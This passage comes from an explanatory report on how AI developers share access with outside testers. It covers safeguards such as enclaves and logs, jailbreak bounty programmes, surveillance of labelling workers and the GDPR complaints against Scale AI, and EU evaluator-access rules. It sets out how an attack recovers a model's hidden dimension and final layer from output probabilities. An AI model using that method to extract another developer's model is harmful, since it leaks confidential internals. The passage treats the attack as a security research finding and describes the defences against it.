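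Suppose the list has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. Each set of scores then has 100,000 entries, but every set is a mix of the same 2,000 columns of the table. An outsider can send several thousand different prompts, collect the scores and calculate how many independent patterns they contain. The count stops rising at 2,000, even if the outsider sends more prompts. This number, called the hidden dimension, is a good clue to the size of the whole model.

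Models usually output probabilities instead of raw scores. The method still works because the logarithm of each probability differs from the raw score by the same amount for every word in that answer.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) carried out such an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, using the same service as ordinary customers. For under $20, they recovered the whole final tables of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of the much more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its table would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

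A tester who receives full probabilities could do the same more easily. Evaluations often use several thousand prompts, so the developer might not notice. But the attack recovers only one of the model's many layers, and a model's size reveals little about how its developer trained it. The attack does leak confidential information, but that is not a strong reason to withhold probabilities from a tester who needs them. The developer can also limit the risk by returning probabilities for only the few most likely words, or by adding a little random error.

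### Technical safeguards

Many of the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues recommend come from industries where auditors routinely see secrets. The report's earlier cases suggest that AI companies use some of them, but often incompletely.

| Safeguard | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Testers use the model over the internet and never hold the weights | The normal arrangement for closed models |
| Logs of who used what | In use, though METR and Anthropic both missed misuse for weeks |
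| Least privilege, meaning access only to what the task requires | In use for knowledge at METR, but apparently not enforced for Mythos Preview |
| Temporary accounts that switch themselves off | Common in other industries, with little public evidence for AI testers |
| Work inside the developer | In use at OpenAI since autumn 2026 |
| Interfaces that expose internals without the weights | Partly in use, for retraining and probabilities; proposed for full white-box access |
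| Guarded reading rooms | Proposed |
| Secure enclaves | Proposed for routine testing |

Temporary accounts would be useful because the developer sets the end date when creating the account, so nobody has to remember to close it when a contract finishes. An expiry date wouldn't have helped much with the METR theft if the researcher still needed the token, but it would limit what a thief could do with a token from a finished project.

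Logs are useful only if someone reviews them and each entry identifies a person, not just a vendor. For documents, they should record which files each person opened, which Scale AI could not have learned from its open links. After a leak, the developer can use these records, or a different watermark in each copy, to narrow the list of suspects.

Interfaces are the most promising of the partly used safeguards. The developer keeps the model on its own machines and writes software that lets testers give a limited set of instructions, such as retraining a private copy on their own data. Developers have already let outsiders retrain models this way and have offered some control over how a model picks words. Full white-box access is harder to provide through an interface because testers want to run experiments that the developer did not foresee. The more freely the software lets testers read the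 model's internals, the closer they get to being able to rebuild the model.

Testing on the developer's premises avoids some of this, because staff can see what the tester is doing and the data never leaves the building. Other industries also escort visitors and keep their devices off the wireless network. Visitors can still remember what they saw, so OpenAI's cool-off periods for assessors are needed even with these measures.

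A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that processes data that even the machine's operator cannot read. In a model test, the developer would load its encrypted weights and the tester its encrypted questions. The chip first gives both sides a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. If they are satisfied, they release their keys, and the chip decrypts the weights and questions inside the enclave and outputs only the results they agreed on. Neither side sees the other's data.

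Charnock and colleagues list enclaves among existing safeguards, but write that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale. For example, all parties still have to be online at the same time. An enclave also protects only what stays inside it, so if the agreed results include the model's full answers to questions about toxins, the tester receives those answers and can leak them.

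Zero-knowledge proofs, which are at an earlier stage, would let a developer prove a statement about a model mathematically without revealing anything else. They might show that a published score came from a particular model. They could not replace a tester who explores the model for things nobody has thought to make a statement about.

### Choosing and watching the people

Developers have mostly reserved the deepest access for testers they trust. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of the design and known weaknesses. A government institute has no rival clients and is unlikely to sell what it learns, but the UK institute's July incident showed that one can still lose control of a test.

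Individuals usually have to apply. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report ways to misuse its products. The public scheme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI handles the dangerous ones in private campaigns, such as those on biological risk, and researchers must apply to join. The public scheme does cover other problems, including answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning.

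In its 2025 biology campaign for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI invited specialists it already trusted and reviewed applications from others. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the campaign's dangerous questions. Participants had to sign an NDA covering their prompts, the model's answers and whatever they found.

Critics of such agreements can fairly object that the public never learns how many people succeeded or how long the weakness lasted. A researcher who refuses to sign can test the public model independently and publish the results, but gives up the prize. In biology, there is a good reason to keep the prompt and the answers secret, since a working jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. That reason doesn't apply to the number of successful attacks, which OpenAI could publish after fixing the weaknesses they exploited.

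Labelling vendors rely much more on background checks and software. Ifeng.com's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer who took work with Mercor and asked to be called Katya because she feared retaliation. To start, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. She joined a channel with several hundred other people, and nobody told her which company's model they were training. Managers called the company "the client" and used codenames for the projects.

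A worker who identified the client could not tell anyone, including colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, workers may describe their job only as giving expertise in their field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models. Some are so afraid of breaking the rules that they replace even the project codenames when they talk online, for example by calling Raven "Poe".

The monitoring software, Insightful, records working time to the second and tracks what the worker does on the computer. Mercor uses it to keep accurate hours and to catch people who use AI to write data that clients pay for as human work. Mercor may deduct time that the software marks as unproductive. Ifeng.com does not report confidentiality as one of Mercor's reasons.

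Monitoring software such as Insightful can also work against confidentiality. One worker had to write tasks that a chatbot would fail, and managers cut the time for each from eight hours to three and a half. She switched Insightful off, pasted her prompts into ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and asked how to make the tasks harder. She seems to have wanted only to keep her job, but she gave a client's unpublished test material to two other companies. More time for each task would probably have protected the client better than closer monitoring, since she knew when the software was off.

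### The complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its freelance platform, Outlier. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each is on behalf of one worker, with two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator leads the case, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions. None had ruled by the end of October.

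noyb alleges that Scale broke the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, by letting other companies' tracking tools run while people worked, by making workers repeat face and identity checks, and by ignoring requests from workers for their own data. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) quotes Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who works on the subject, who said that such surveillance would be unacceptable in any other kind of job in the EU.

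EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic on 22 May showed connections to trackers linked to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. The French complaint alleges that one of those firms, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing and sent data every few seconds. Reuters counted as many as 19 trackers in the filings it reviewed.

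The trackers named in noyb's complaint may put the confidential work of Scale's clients at risk. They include trackers from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Facebook, which Meta owns, and both parent companies build AI models. If a tracker records what a worker types, it may record a client's confidential prompts. Nobody has shown that this happened, and companies can set such tools to ignore text fields. But a client that pays for secrecy has reason to ask Scale which outside companies receive data from the pages where its work is done.

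Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. It told Reuters that its checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and make sure people are paid correctly. It also said it doesn't sell workers' personal data, and that workers switch on the screen-recording tool themselves on the projects that use it.

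The risk of fraud could justify repeated face checks. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including an advertisement that showed an Outlier dashboard. If strangers can buy a vetted worker's account, Scale needs some way to confirm after sign-up that the same person is working, but that doesn't explain why an advertising tracker should run on the same pages.

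Scale's claim about consent is weaker. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, compared the company's reply with Scale's notice on screen monitoring, dated 19 August. In the notice, Scale says that it relies on its legitimate interests under the GDPR, not on consent. That legal ground requires Scale to weigh its needs against the workers' rights. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it. Regulators tend to doubt consent given on such terms, which may be why Scale's lawyers chose legitimate interests.

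That legal ground is not enough for the face checks if they count as biometric identification, because the GDPR sets stricter conditions for such data. Scale's privacy policy lets it keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. The Mercor breach showed what thieves can take from a vendor that stores such records.

The notice describes a tool that takes a picture of the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The pictures can include open private messages. Scale deletes most pictures after seven days and video after 90 days. The tool could help protect confidentiality by catching someone copying a client's instructions into another program. But it won't catch a worker who photographs the screen with a phone, and the pictures are extra copies of the client's material until Scale deletes them.

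*Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covers a report by noyb's partners that also accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work. If so, Scale is closely watching people it has given reason to resent it. A vendor could reduce both problems by keeping sensitive projects to a smaller group on steadier contracts, although this would cost more and large orders would take longer to fill.

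### What developers owe testers

Testers also have secrets, mainly their unpublished questions and the jailbreaks they have found. Canada's AI safety institute argues, in a paper summarised by UK AISI, that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and jailbreak details, to prevent misuse and to keep the material out of models' training data.

When testers send questions to a model over the internet, the developer receives them all. It could spoil the test by training its next model on them, either deliberately or because they were in a large set of stored conversations. It could also read them during the test and learn what the testers were worried about.

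Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise not to store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission. Meta has refused to sign the code, so this promise does not bind every large developer.

The rule against storing transcripts conflicts with good security. Anthropic found the Irregular incidents by searching stored transcripts, and a developer that keeps none can't check whether someone has used a helpful-only model for a real attack. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to record which account used which model, when and how much, and for the tester to keep the full transcripts and be required to hand them over after an incident. The developer's records would have been enough to reveal an unapproved account on Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's search would have been possible only if Irregular had kept complete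 records and agreed in advance to share them. Testers can also let the developer store transcripts on condition that it uses them only for security.

Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. Developers may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or an even more innovative approach. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

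Best practice means what developers of such models accept among themselves. If they all gave testers little access, that would be best practice. The requirement that access suit its purpose limits how far they can lower the standard, and Charnock and colleagues note that following best practice isn't necessarily enough to comply. A developer and its regulator could still disagree for a long time about what access a particular test needed.

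The code is more concrete in places, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outsiders had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a launch, developers must also give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. Developers generally cannot delay publication of this post-launch testing by more than 30 business days, and they cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These terms are much more generous than OpenAI's 2025 wording for suppliers, but they do not cover findings about a model that never launches.

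An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially or operationally and is free to reach its own conclusions. A vendor that earns most of its income from one developer would presumably fail this test. A vendor with four large clients might count as independent of each, even though it would hesitate to offend any of them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the final text kept outside evaluation as a requirement after earlier discussions about dropping it. The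 code allows exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) leaves more to the developer's discretion. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest AI companies fund, and presents outside assessments as a supplement to internal ones, for use "where appropriate". The phrase concerns whether to bring in outsiders at all, a question that signatories of the code have mostly settled. They have to decide how much to show the outsiders.

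The evaluators have written a standard too, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a tester needs "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, that includes the model's standing instructions and known weaknesses, information about its training, and the developer's own results. If customers will be able to retrain a model, testers should be able to as well.

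That last rule is good because it ties testers' access to what the public will have, which anyone can check. The rest of AEF-1 leaves the same gap as the code, since the developer and evaluator still have to agree on what is sufficient. An evaluator can refuse the job if a developer offers too little, but the developer may then find a less demanding evaluator or launch without an outside test. AEF-1 will have more effect if the main evaluators all refuse work below its minimum, and if developers that want a respected evaluator to test their model before launch have no other options.
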